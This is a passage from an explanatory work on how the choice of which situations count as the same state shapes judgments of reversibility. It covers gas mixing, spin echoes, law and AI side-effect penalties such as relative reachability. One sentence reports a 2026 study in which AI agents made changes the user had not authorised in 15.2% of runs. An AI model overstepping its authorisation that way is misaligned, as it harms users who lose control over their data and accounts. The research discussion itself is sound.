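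Clarke and colleagues use a stricter condition, under which there is an arrow from B to A only if every member of B has a move to every member of A. This would also guarantee exact return, because b1 would have a move to a1 itself. The counter fails this condition because it can't jump from 3 to every even number. They report that requiring such exactness generally allows very little simplification, so designers mostly have to settle for weaker guarantees.

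A bisimulation guarantees correct verdicts about cells, but verdicts can be correct without one. Suppose the clerk has shut the cabinet and left its key with the porter. She can fetch the key and then open the cabinet, so she can return to "open" from both "locked, key with porter" and "locked, key in pocket". Only the second has a direct move to "open", so merging the two is not a bisimulation. The permissive verdict, "reversible", is still correct, but the cautious verdict is wrong because the rule is applied to single moves. The designer could fix this by treating "fetch the key and open the cabinet" as one action.

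Research on agents that learn from rewards uses the same idea. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe agents that find solutions faster by ignoring irrelevant information and treating groups of states as the same. What counts as irrelevant depends on the method. A survey, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), includes a strict method called *stochastic bisimulation*, which merges two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each cell. The probability condition makes coarse predictions about return to a cell correct. The reward condition isn't needed for those predictions, but these agents also have to judge how good a state is. It presupposes that someone has already specified the rewards.

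### Averages over a cell

Many coarse models give each arrow a single probability instead of making it permissive or cautious. If the members of a cell behave differently, the designer may average their probabilities. Case 4 shows what can go wrong. The cabinet is as in case 3, with the key in the clerk's pocket in b1 and inside the cabinet in b2, but the clerk shut the door without noticing where the key was. The two states are equally likely, and a failed attempt to open the cabinet doesn't move the key.

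An attempt succeeds from b1 and fails from b2, so the average is 0.5. In a *memoryless* model the chance of success depends only on the current cell, not on earlier attempts. Each new attempt then has the same chance of 0.5, and the probability of having opened the cabinet within n attempts is 1 − 0.5ⁿ:

| Attempts | Averaged model | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
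| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.5 |

The averaged model is right only about the first attempt. If that attempt fails, the key must be inside and no later attempt can succeed, but the model still assigns each one a probability of 0.5. Averaging treats a fixed fact that the clerk doesn't know as a new chance event on each attempt. By the planning definition, shutting the cabinet then counts as strongly reversible in this model, because the clerk is certain to get it open eventually. With a discount of 0.9 per attempt, its reachability score is about 0.82, the same as for a door that closes half the time, while the true score is 0.45.

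More generally, suppose that failures leave the fine state unchanged, and let q be the probability that an attempt fails from a given member of the cell. The true probability of n failures in a row is the average of qⁿ over the members, but the averaged model uses (average of q)ⁿ, which is smaller when n is at least 2 and q differs between members. The averaged model therefore overstates the chance of return whenever the agent can try more than once from such a cell. For example, if attempts succeed with probability 0.6 from one member and 0.9 from another, and both members are equally likely, the model gives a 0.984 chance of return within three attempts, but the true chance is 0.9675.

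Averages can also make a reversible action look irreversible. If the clerk requires a 90% chance of opening the cabinet on the first attempt, the average of 50% is too low, so she won't shut it. Yet if the key is in her pocket, she is certain to succeed.

One alternative is to keep a range instead of an average. *Theoretical Foundations for Abstraction-Based Probabilistic Planning* (Ha and Haddawy, 1996) defines an abstract action as one that leads to a set of probability distributions, where other frameworks use a single distribution. For the members with chances of 0.6 and 0.9, this gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for one attempt and 0.936 to 0.999 for three. The lower end corresponds to the cautious rule and the upper end to the permissive rule. For the cabinet, the range is 0 to 1 however often the clerk tries. This is uninformative, but unlike the average, it gives her no reason to expect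 that trying again will help.

An agent that learns its model from experience may not notice the problem. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) note in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* that many learning methods guarantee an accurate model, and that merging states can também carry a guarantee, but that no such guarantees were available for an agent that sees only merged states while it learns. The cabinet example suggests why these guarantees are hard to get. If the clerk records only her first attempt on each of many days, she finds that half succeed. If she records every attempt and gives up after ten, two typical days bring one success in eleven attempts, so her estimate falls to about 0.09. The estimates differ because of how long she kept trying, and she could not learn from either one that she should look for the key before she shuts the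 door.

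## When two situations count as the same state

We compared coarse and fine models without explaining how to decide which situations belong in the same cell. This decision is hardest when two situations look alike but differ in their parts or their past. Physics is a good place to start because we can calculate the decision's energy consequences.

### Mixing two gases

A partition divides a box in half. Each half holds one mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, at the same temperature and pressure. An experimenter removes the partition, and the molecules spread through the whole box. Can she put the gas back as it was?

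If one half held helium and the other argon, putting the partition back leaves a mixture on both sides, and she needs energy to separate the gases. If both halves held argon, she only has to put the partition back. Each half then contains a mole of argon at the old temperature and pressure, although about half of its molecules started on the other side.

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, traces the explanation to the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, who worked it out in the 1870s. Thermodynamics describes a gas by a few quantities that an experimenter can observe or control, such as its composition, volume and energy. Restoring a gas therefore means reaching any arrangement of molecules that has the old values of those quantities, even if individual molecules are in different positions. If the two halves held helium and argon, each molecule has to return to its own half, but if both held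 argon, no particular molecule has to return. When two gases become identical, Jaynes writes, the abrupt change is in "what you and I mean by the words 'restore' and 'reversible'".

A thermodynamic state is thus a cell of molecular arrangements, and its *entropy* measures the size of the cell. If W is the number of arrangements in the cell, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is a constant of nature. When helium and argon mix, each molecule can be in either half instead of only one, which doubles W once for every molecule. With N molecules of each gas, W grows by a factor of 2²ᴺ, so

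ΔS = k ln 2²ᴺ = 2Nk ln 2 = 2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 J/K

where R, the gas constant, is N times k for one mole. Separating the gases at a constant temperature T takes work of at least T × ΔS. At 300 K, which is a warm room, that comes to about 3.5 kJ, enough to lift a 70 kg person five metres. With argon on both sides, the original cell already includes every way of dividing the molecules equally between the halves. Removing the partition makes the cell no larger to any measurable extent, so the entropy stays the same and the undo is free.

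The 3.5 kJ doesn't depend on how different the gases are. In theory, two gases that differ in a single obscure property take as much work to separate as helium and argon, while two identical gases take none. *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality* (Dieks, 2018) reports an apparent consensus that this jump is not mysterious, because in any actual situation someone either can separate the gases or can't.

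Jaynes uses an invented example to show that two people can assign different entropy changes to the same event. Suppose argon has always come in two kinds, A1 and A2, identical except that A2 dissolves in "whifnium", an undiscovered element. Experimenters today assign zero entropy change to mixing argon with argon, and every measurement they can make agrees. Once whifnium is discovered, they can build a piston that lets A2 through and blocks A1. One mole of A1 that pushes this piston until it fills the whole box does RT ln 2 of work, about 1.7 kJ at 300 K. A second invented element, "whafnium", lets A1 through and blocks A2, so a second piston yields another 1.7 kJ. If the experimenter slowly pushes both pistons back, she returns the work and separates the gases again.

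| What the experimenter does with a mole of A1 and a mole of A2 | What she can tell apart | Work needed to restore the original state at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the partition | One kind of argon | None, because she only puts the partition back |
| Removes the partition | A1 and A2 | At least 3.5 kJ |
| Mixes the gases through the two pistons | A1 and A2 | The 3.5 kJ that she got from the pistons |

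The first two rows can describe the same event, down to the path of each molecule, without either experimenter being mistaken. Undoing the event takes more work under the finer description, and splitting cells can never reduce the work required.

In this example, the sameness relation and the available actions change together, because the experimenter learns to tell the gases apart by acquiring a material that separates them. But they don't have to. Someone who had only read that two kinds of argon exist would know that mixing them loses something, but she couldn't undo the mixing without whifnium or whafnium.

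The example also shows that a person can lose the chance to extract work without noticing. Before the discovery, a chemist might by rare chance have owned one bottle of pure A1 and one of pure A2. Mixing them would have destroyed the chance of getting 3.5 kJ of work, and no instrument of her time could have detected the loss. A later chemist could make the same mistake if, as Jaynes imagines, A2 itself turned out to consist of two kinds, and so on without end.

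However, an observer may see evidence that their cells are too large. Someone who knows of only one kind of argon and watches the two pistons will see the gas return to its initial state while heat from the surroundings turns entirely into work, which appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics. Jaynes recommends looking for a variable missing from the description before announcing such a violation.

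### Entropy, cost and reachability

A process is thermodynamically irreversible if it raises the total entropy of a system and its surroundings, even if the system's earlier state can still be reached. Restoring the system would leave a change elsewhere, such as a weight that has dropped or heat that has passed from a hot body to a cold one. By the planning definitions, mixing helium with argon is still reversible if the model leaves out the fuel that the separating machine burns, just as an expensive reverse plan works in a model that leaves out money.

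Conversely, a process can be thermodynamically reversible even when the molecules can't be returned to where they started. Mixing argon with argon doesn't raise the entropy, so it is thermodynamically reversible. Yet Jaynes points out that no apparatus could return the molecules to the halves they came from unless someone had followed each one along its whole path.

Even helium and argon might separate by themselves. The molecules move at random, so at any moment there is some chance that each is in its original half. This chance is 1 in 1,024 with ten molecules, about 1 in 10³⁰ with a hundred, and 1 in a number with more than 10²³ digits with two moles. Gibbs therefore concluded that the impossibility of such an event seems to be "reduced to improbability". Since weak reversibility requires only some chance of return, an agent could weakly reverse the mixing by waiting. Separation is too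 unlikely to rely on, but because it is possible, an increase in entropy doesn't by itself make the old state unreachable.

### A signal that comes back

People sometimes call a loss irreversible because their description leaves out the information they would need to reverse it. The physicist Erwin Hahn found a clear case in liquids such as glycerine. The hydrogen nuclei act as tiny magnets, and in a strong magnetic field they can circle around the field's direction like tilted spinning tops. A short pulse of radio waves makes them circle in step, and together they produce a small voltage in a coil. But the magnet's field is never perfectly uniform, so some nuclei circle slightly faster than others. They get out of step, their effects on the coil cancel, and the voltage dies away.

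Hahn (1950), in *Spin Echoes*, describes how, if the experimenter sends a second pulse at a time τ after the first, the signal reappears at time 2τ, although no pulse arrives then.

Hahn's *Free Nuclear Induction* explains the timing with an analogy. Runners with different but constant speeds leave a starting line together and soon spread around the track. At time τ the referee fires a gun, and all of them turn and run back at their old speeds. Each runner covers the distance already run, which takes another τ at any speed, so they all reach the starting line together at 2τ. The return isn't exact, because they now face the other way, but a spectator who only notices whether the runners are bunched at the line would see the original situation again.

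The second pulse doesn't make the nuclei circle backwards. In the simplest version of the experiment, it flips them so that a nucleus ahead of the average by some angle is now behind it by the same angle. A nucleus that gains an angle δ on the average every second is ahead by δτ just before the second pulse and by −δτ just after it. After a further time t it is ahead by

−δτ + δt

which is zero at t = τ for every nucleus, whatever its δ. They are then all in step, and the signal is back.

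A coarse model that records only signal strength has a single state, "no signal", for both liquid whose signal has just faded and liquid that nobody has touched for hours. The same pulse produces an echo in the first but not in the second, so, as with the locked cabinet and its key, one state covers situations with different futures. In Hahn's account, the nuclei still have definite positions relative to one another after the signal has gone, and each position depends on that nucleus's past. The definition of restoring the signal stayed the same throughout, and the fading looked irreversible because the model of signal strength left out those positions.

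The experimenter can't wait indefinitely, because the positions become disordered too. Hahn compares this to runners who tire, change speed or drop out. Nuclei exchange energy with their neighbours, and molecules drift into places where the field is different. In liquids, this can take from a fraction of a millisecond to several seconds. Suppose the echo decays exponentially with a time constant of one second. A second pulse then brings back about 37% of the signal if it comes after half a second, but only 2% if it comes after two seconds. The experimenter can't tell from a silent coil whether it is too late to recover the signal.

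Some writers have presented the spin echo as a realisation of the physicist Josef Loschmidt's idea of reversing the motion of every molecule in a gas so that the gas returns to its earlier state. Jeener (2023), in *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, objects that Hahn's explanation implies no violation of the second law. Whether entropy falls during the echo also depends on the description used. An entropy that ignores how the nuclei are positioned relative to one another rises as the signal fades and falls as it returns. An entropy that includes those relations doesn't fall during the echo, because the order was there all along. The molecules of a mixed gas may also carry traces of where they came from, but nobody has a pulse that can reverse all their motions.

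### Tracking everything or nothing

The clerk who counted every difference found that keeping a letter was as irreversible as burning it. Likewise, in a model that tracks every molecule, even doing nothing is irreversible, because the molecules in an untouched box of argon will all be somewhere else a second later.

| What counts as the same state | Doing nothing | Mixing argon with argon | Mixing helium with argon |
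|---|---|---|---|
| Same position and speed of every molecule | Irreversible in practice | Irreversible in practice | Irreversible in practice |
| Same gases in the same halves | Reversible | Reversible for free | Reversible at a cost |
| Everything | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible |

Only the middle row gives the agent a reason to prefer one action to another.

Krakovna, who helped devise the reachability measure, has raised this problem for *impact measures* in general, which score how much an agent's actions change the world. Her greatest concern is that irrelevant factors, such as heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules, could dominate the score in the real world. As a partial remedy, she considers limiting what the agent can perceive. An agent that can't perceive air molecules will merge all the states that differ only in their positions, as people do. But people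 can't always perceive a poisonous gas either, so an agent with human senses might merge a safe room with a deadly one. Limiting perception removes differences that are hard to detect, some of which matter a great deal.

Krakovna's next concern is butterfly effects, such as a different route to work eventually changing which people are born. She observes that people avoid responsibility for everything by counting only effects that are easy to predict. An agent given the same exemption might have an incentive to cause unpredictable effects deliberately. The easiest solution she sees is to limit how well the agent can model its effects, which would also make it less useful. Merging states doesn't solve this problem. A model can leave out air molecules without missing anything important, but merging futures with different people in them means treating those people as interchangeable.

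The third concern is a chaotic world, in which every choice, including inaction, leads to a separate branch of history and no two branches ever contain the same state. Krakovna replies that an agent can still have options in such a world, even though exact return is impossible. If the agent breaks a vase, having a vase in the room becomes harder to achieve than if it had left the vase alone, even though the two branches also differ in countless other ways. An agent can therefore compare actions by what it could still achieve after each one.

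This reply works because the goal "there is a vase in the room" treats all arrangements of the air as the same, whereas a model of individual molecules treats them as different states. A goal that required one particular molecule to be in one particular place would make irrelevant factors matter again. Krakovna accordingly expects chaos to cause no trouble only if someone can find a set of goals that irrelevant factors don't dominate. The designer no longer has to decide directly which states count as the same, but she still has to choose the goals, and each goal determines which states it treats as the same.

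### The past as part of the state

A designer can make every action irreversible the first time the agent takes it by adding a permanent fact to the state for each one, such as "someone has opened this window". If the state lists everything that has happened, the list only grows, so no state can occur twice and no action is reversible, even the hundredth time the agent takes it.

A molecule could by chance return to its old position, but no later event can make it false that someone once removed the partition. If the agent's description of a state includes that fact, the agent cannot return to the earlier state, even with better tools or more time.

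Everyday judgments about marriage depend on which situations count as the same state. Sunstein remarks that marriage is irreversible in one sense even where divorce is easy, because the couple will still have been married for the period in between. A registrar checking whether people are free to marry treats a divorced person and a person who has never married as being in the same state. A relative with strong views about divorce treats them as being in different states, even though the relative and the registrar know the same facts about the couple.

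Since a state that includes the whole past is useless, someone has to decide which past events belong in it. Often none do, because people are interested in the past only for what it tells them about the present. Somebody buying a used car asks about accidents because the frame may be bent. If she had a detailed enough description of the car's current condition, she would not need its history. Similarly, a debt arises from a past loan, but the borrower's bank cares whether he owes anything today, and he can return to owing nothing by paying.

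One way to test whether a person values the past for its own sake is to imagine offering them a replica identical to the original in every present detail. The car buyer stops worrying if she is offered such a replica of a car that has never been in an accident. The clerk's employer, who wants the sheets his mother wrote on, may still refuse a perfect replica of the letter. For him, the state has to include whether his mother wrote on the sheet.

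A1 and A2, the two kinds of argon, behave differently in a test that nobody has performed yet, whereas no test could tell a perfect replica from its original. One reason to keep an original is that future researchers may invent new tests. That reason applies to both argon and letters, but it weakens as copies get more exact, while a reason based purely on the original's history does not.

### Restored landscapes

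The philosopher Robert Elliot argued in *Faking Nature* (1982) that the value of wild places depends on their history. He was responding to the claim that a mining company does no lasting harm to a landscape if it restores the landscape afterwards. He compared a restored landscape to a forged painting, which lacks some of the original's value even if the two look the same, because part of that value came from how the original was made. Sunstein takes a similar example from *Green Political Theory*, by Robert Goodin. People may value a wild river for its origins and history, and for them an artificial watercourse would not adequately replace it. Sunstein suggests that such a view might rest on the idea that natural processes have value in themselves, and grants that some readers will find this implausible.

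The comparison with forgery makes Elliot's view easier to believe. Somebody who learns that a painting on her wall is a forgery feels that she has lost something, though the canvas hasn't changed. But part of her objection is that a dealer deceived her, while a mining company that puts up a sign saying "restored in 1998" deceives nobody. She may also have valued the painting as evidence of how the artist worked, which is the car buyer's kind of reason. To reach Elliot's conclusion, a person has to prefer the original even after setting aside deception and evidence. Some people do, as the employer with the letter might, while a hiker may be content with the restored landscape. The physical facts about the two landscapes can't prove either preference wrong.

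People who accept Elliot's view also have to say which events break the connection with the past. A mine presumably does. But if every human contact did, a walker who left footprints would do irreversible harm, and the concept would again be useless because nearly every action would count as irreversible. A usable choice is the fact "nobody has ever mined this valley", which makes the first mine irreversible but not most other actions.

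A sameness relation that includes the valley's history would, on its own, protect the valley only once. After the first mine has closed and the company has replanted the trees, the valley is still a place that has been mined. An agent that cared only about whether the valley had ever been mined would have no reason to spare the new forest from a second mine. It would also have no reason to want the replanting, since a bare pit and a restored forest are equally far from a valley that was never mined. Most people who agree with Elliot presumably care about the trees and animals too, so they also need a sameness relation that ignores history. The first mine can then be irreversible under one relation and reversible under the other. An official who reports only that the damage is "irreversible" leaves out what replanting could restore.

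### Irreversible harm in law and philosophy

Lawmakers have to use the concept of irreversibility without first settling when two situations count as the same state. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. Taken literally, this would cover everything an agency does, because every act is irreversible if the situations before and after it are described in enough detail.

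Sunstein thinks environmentalists use "irreversible" more narrowly, to mean a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but no reason for special precautions. He also doubts that there is a sharp line between reversible and irreversible harm, since people can often restore a damaged area if they spend enough. On this reading, irreversibility is one aspect of how serious a harm is. This fits the way people talk, but an agent needs to judge separately whether a loss can be undone and whether it is important. Someone who hears only that a harm is "not irreversible" can't tell whether it is repairable or merely small.

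Sunstein offers two specific conceptions of irreversibility. The first is option value. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, had already proposed that when regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. The second is *incommensurability*, which comes from environmental ethics. In his account, people who mourn the loss of a species or a beach mean that it was different in kind from money and that nothing can take its place. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, describes such losses as distinctive or even unique, and notes that the concept of irreversibility also plays a large role in medicine and public health.

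Incommensurability is largely a claim about which situations count as the same state. Suppose an economist values a beach at $10 million. If reversing a loss requires only a return to a state at least as good as the original, then giving the town $10 million reverses the loss of its beach. A resident who thinks the beach has no substitute counts "beach" and "no beach, but $10 million" as different states, so for her the payment isn't a return. Sunstein adds that she need not think the beach is infinitely valuable, because people constantly make trade-offs between things that differ in kind. They will pay something to save a species, but not everything they have.

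A loss is irreversible only if nothing counts as a substitute and the original also can't come back, as with an extinct species. A stolen painting may have no substitute, but the police can find and return it. A burnt banknote is gone for good, but another note replaces it completely. Sunstein's second conception covers whether anything counts as a substitute. Whether the original can come back depends on the dynamics, so no theory of value can determine it.

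The person who suffers a loss may be the only one who knows what would make up for it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also counts losses as irreparable when something can be done but is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. A judge deciding whether a payment or a replacement restores what a claimant had can't observe which situations the claimant counts as the same, and the claimant may have reasons to exaggerate how much small differences matter to them.

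American courts face this problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until the court decides the case. Applicants generally have to show that they would suffer irreparable harm without the order. Some appeal courts used to presume such harm whenever the environment was at stake. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987, although it said that environmental injury is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it. Sunstein uses a ban on using a logging road to show why a presumption can fail. If the ban stops foresters from removing diseased trees, the infection may spread through the forest, so the injunction could also cause irreparable harm.

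In a 1989 opinion, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that damage occurs when officials approve a project without studying its environmental effects, because people are reluctant to tear down what they have started to build. The trees and soil may be the same the day after the decision as the day before, so a model of the site alone would treat the two days as the same state. But the officials are now less likely to preserve the forest. A model that predicts whether the forest will survive has to include their commitment in the state, much as the clerk's model of the cabinet had to include the location of the key.

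Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each sense, he identifies an ontology, meaning the things the word applies to, and asks whether the word is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The same event can be reversible in one sense and irreversible in another. When a self-employed carpenter breaks an arm, both the break and the healing raise total entropy, so the injury is thermodynamically irreversible. It is medically reversible if the arm regains its strength, but economically irreversible because the carpenter never recovers the income lost during the weeks off work.

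Describing and evaluating are harder to separate than the three labels may suggest. An experimenter can calculate the figure of 11.5 J/K for mixed gases from physics only after deciding which gases to distinguish. In this case, the decision depends on what she can measure and control, so it doesn't require a judgment about what is good. A doctor who calls an arm healed, however, needs a standard for what an arm should be able to do, and a patient who plays the violin might hold a stricter standard than the carpenter.

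Researchers often leave such standards unstated. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of the concepts of reversibility and irreversibility, and found that 74.7% gave no explicit definition (*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, 2025). Many did specify a timescale. Buhr and colleagues cite two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a political time horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. An ice sheet that needed 5,000 years to grow back would be lost on the political horizon but could return within the 10,000-year ethical one.

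They call this the relative sense of irreversibility and contrast it with a categorical sense, in which no reversal is possible at all, as with extinction. The categorical sense doesn't depend on a timescale, but it still depends on a sameness relation. Suppose geneticists bred an animal with the same genes as an extinct species. Someone who defines a species by its genes would say the species was back, but someone who requires an unbroken line of descent would say it was still extinct and that no advance in genetics could change that.

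## How the description sets the size of the loss

Some tasks require an irreversible step. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and once it has done so, a test that only detects whether something irreversible has happened gives it no reason to avoid damaging the rest of the kitchen. The robot needs to know how much each action makes unreachable. That amount is even more sensitive to the choice of states than the yes-or-no result is.

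### One vase or a hundred

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings. One simple penalty is *unreachability*, 1 − R, where R is the reachability of a reference state from the current state. The reference state may be the agent's starting state or the state that inaction would have produced, and this choice affects which changes incur a penalty.

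Without discounting, an action that rules out any return to the reference state receives the maximum penalty of 1. The penalty for breaking one vase is therefore the same as for breaking a hundred. A summary of the research from the Future of Life Institute calls this a "what the hell effect", because after one irreversible action the agent has no incentive to avoid others.

*Relative reachability* looks at access to every state instead of only one:

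d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the reference state and |S| is the number of states in the model. For each state x, the formula takes the drop in reachability from s′ to s, counts any increase as zero, and averages the results. If nothing depends on chance and there is no discount, each reachability value R is either 0 or 1. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the reference state but can't reach now.

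In Krakovna and colleagues' worked example there are two vases, each whole or broken, which makes four states. An agent that breaks the first vase loses access to the two states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking both leaves one state and raises the penalty to 0.75. With more vases, the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. It is 0.999 for ten broken vases and almost exactly 1 for a hundred, so the later vases add very little.

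The researchers tested both penalties on the small grid where an agent has to push a box out of its way. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one point per move, so the shortest route, which traps the box in a corner, earned slightly more than the safe detour. A score hidden from the agent was 0 for trapping the box and 1 for taking the detour. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 on this measure and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1. Neither route allows an exact return, so only relative reachability distinguishes them, by counting the many extra states that a trapped box puts out of reach.

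This is early evidence from a very small world. The researchers used the hidden score to choose how heavily to weight each penalty, which a designer couldn't do without already knowing the right behaviour. Counting states worked partly because a state in this grid records little more than where the agent and the box are, so there was nothing irrelevant to count.

Later work has extended the idea, though much of it still uses small worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for remaining able to do an unknown second task, reaching a randomly chosen state. In worlds without chance, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. An exact version of the method never trapped the box, while a neural network that approximated it averaged 0.22 side effects per attempt. In a puzzle with three boxes, the exact version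 ran out of memory, and the approximation caused 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty.

Two papers from 2026 rely less on counting states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on attainable utility, a related measure that scores goals instead of states, and lets the designer supply any scoring function. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tests AI agents on email, calendar and ticket tasks by checking whether each change was within what the user had authorised. It found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs.

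### A vase and a radio

Relative reachability gives every state the same importance, so an object that the model divides into more states counts for more. Suppose a room contains a vase and a radio. The model records whether each object is working or smashed and, if the radio is working, which of nine stations is on. A robot can retune the radio at will and smash either object, but it can't mend them.

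The model has 2 × 10 = 20 states. Smashing the vase rules out the 10 states in which it is whole, a loss of 0.5. Smashing the radio rules out the 18 states in which it works, a loss of 0.9.

More generally, let two independent objects P and Q have p and q intact forms, which the agent can freely change into one another, and one destroyed form each. There are (p + 1)(q + 1) states, and destroying P puts p(q + 1) of them out of reach. Without discounting,

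loss from destroying P = p(q + 1) / ((p + 1)(q + 1)) = p/(p + 1)

and the loss from destroying Q is q/(q + 1). A third object that neither action affects makes no difference, however finely the model divides it, because it multiplies the lost states and the total equally.

A different model might ignore the station but record which of nine places on the shelf the vase occupies, assuming that the robot can also move the vase around:

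| What the model records about intact objects | Loss from smashing the vase | Loss from smashing the radio |
|---|---|---|
| The radio's station | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The vase's place | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot has to knock over the vase or the radio to get past, it will smash the vase under the first model and the radio under the second. The room, the robot's abilities and the damage are the same in both cases.

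Describing the broken vase in more detail can have the opposite effect. Suppose the model has one state for the whole vase and 99 for different arrangements of its pieces, and the robot can push the pieces around. Smashing the vase then rules out only one state in 100, so the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The smashing looks trivial, although it is still irreversible. If the robot can choose how the vase breaks but can't move the pieces afterwards, smashing it also rules out the other 98 arrangements, and the loss is 0.99.

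One response is to keep the description coarse. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses earlier advice against overly detailed features, and points out that an advanced AI system might benefit from changing its own features to make better predictions. The designer would then lose control over how detailed they are. In the example, a robot that learned to tell radio stations apart would start to protect the radio more than the vase, although nobody had decided that the radio was more important.

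### Weights, samples and similarity

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, because people "often value the reachability of some states much more than others". Weights can stop the loss from depending on how finely the model divides an object. If a designer gives the states with a working radio a total weight of 0.5 and divides it among the stations, the loss from smashing the radio is 0.5 whether there are nine stations or nine hundred. As long as the weights of the fine states add up to the weight of their cell, splitting the cell changes the loss only if the agent can reach some of its states but not others.

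Somebody still has to choose a weight of 0.5 over 0.9 or 0.01, and facts about how radios work don't settle the choice. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the weights from human feedback. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna was unsure whether a separate penalty for side effects has an advantage over just learning what people value. She said people might find a reward easier to interpret if it has an explicit part for low impact.

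The future-task method makes the weights more concrete by treating each one as the probability that someone will later ask for that state. In the first model of the room, giving all states equal probability means assuming that nine out of ten future tasks will need a working radio. A designer could check that assumption against what people actually ask for. But how often people need something, such as a fire extinguisher, is a poor guide to how much they would lose without it.

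A designer may also use a sample of representative states, because an exact calculation has to compare every pair of states, and a model with a million states has about a trillion pairs. The neural network in the 2020 experiments trained on 10 goal states at a time, drawn from a store of 100 that could include only states the agent had encountered. Sampling doesn't remove the original problem, because an object with many recorded forms will usually take up more of the sample. To represent the vase and the radio equally, the designer has to decide that they are the two kinds of thing worth representing.

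In large models, an agent may be unable to reach a particular state but able to reach a very similar one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a version of reachability that gives partial credit for similar states. If δ is the distance between the target and the most similar state in which the agent can remain, the undiscounted reachability in a world without chance is e^(−δ). An exact match (δ = 0) gets full credit. If every other state is infinitely far from the target, the measure again requires exact return.

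Suppose a designer thinks of the radio mainly as an ornament, and so sets the distance between a smashed radio and a working one at 0.5, but sets the distance between a smashed vase and a whole one at 3. In the model that records stations, the losses become

radio: 0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.35

vase: 0.5 × (1 − e^(−3)) ≈ 0.48

The vase now matters more. A designer who cared about listening to music would choose different distances and could get the opposite ranking. The measure still counts the working radio nine times, once for each station, because it gives partial credit for a mended vase that may be nearly as good as the original but makes no adjustment for stations that may be nearly the same option.

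A participant in the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* wrote that relative reachability showed "how value-laden the ontology needs to be" for a statistical measure on states to mean anything.

### Measuring freedom of choice

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to compare how much freedom of choice different menus offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) start from three plausible axioms:

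- Any two menus with only one option each offer equal freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If the same new option is added to two menus, their ranking stays the same.

They prove that anyone who accepts all three has to judge freedom by "simply counting the number of available options", a principle they call naive.

Counting options measures freedom poorly when some of the options are similar. By the first axiom, a traveller's menu with only a red bus offers as much freedom as one with only a train. If a blue bus is added to both menus, the third axiom implies that a choice between a red bus and a blue bus offers as much freedom as a choice between a train and a blue bus. Most travellers would disagree, because the blue bus adds little for somebody who already has the red one. Under the third axiom, the value of an option can't depend on how similar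 it is to the others on the menu.

Undiscounted relative reachability uses the same counting rule in a world without chance. It treats the states the agent can reach as a menu and counts how many of them an action makes unreachable. The nine stations are like nine buses that differ only in colour.

Counting options also requires a way to tell where one ends and the next begins. People can describe any action in ever finer detail, so the number of options has no natural limit. To address this, the philosopher Ian Carter proposed in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) comparing the physical extent of the actions available to a person, using equal units of space and time. Smaller units would increase every count roughly in proportion, so the ratio between any two counts would stay about the same.

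That suits Carter's purpose of measuring how much freedom people have without first judging how valuable their options are, but it is less suitable for an agent trying to avoid serious losses. Lindner and colleagues give an example with a different physical quantity, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system has an incentive to choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because the system then shuts the plant down. Mass is an objective measure, but the damage depends on what the waste is.

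In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed a measure of diversity in which near-duplicates add little. Each attribute has a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. Suppose "is a bus" and "is a train" each have a weight of 1, while "is red" and "is blue" each have a weight of 0.1. A red bus and a blue bus together score 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, while a blue bus and an uncoloured train score 1 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.1. Adding a hundred more blue buses to either set would not change its score.

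The same method would count "has a working radio" once and add a little for each station. If the only attributes are of the form "is this particular option" and all have equal weight, the result is the counting rule again. So counting is one choice of weights, in which options have nothing in common that matters. Nehring and Puppe's method instead requires someone to write an explicit list of attributes, which people can then argue about.

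### Empowerment

Another measure, *empowerment*, starts from information theory. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its sensors at a later time:
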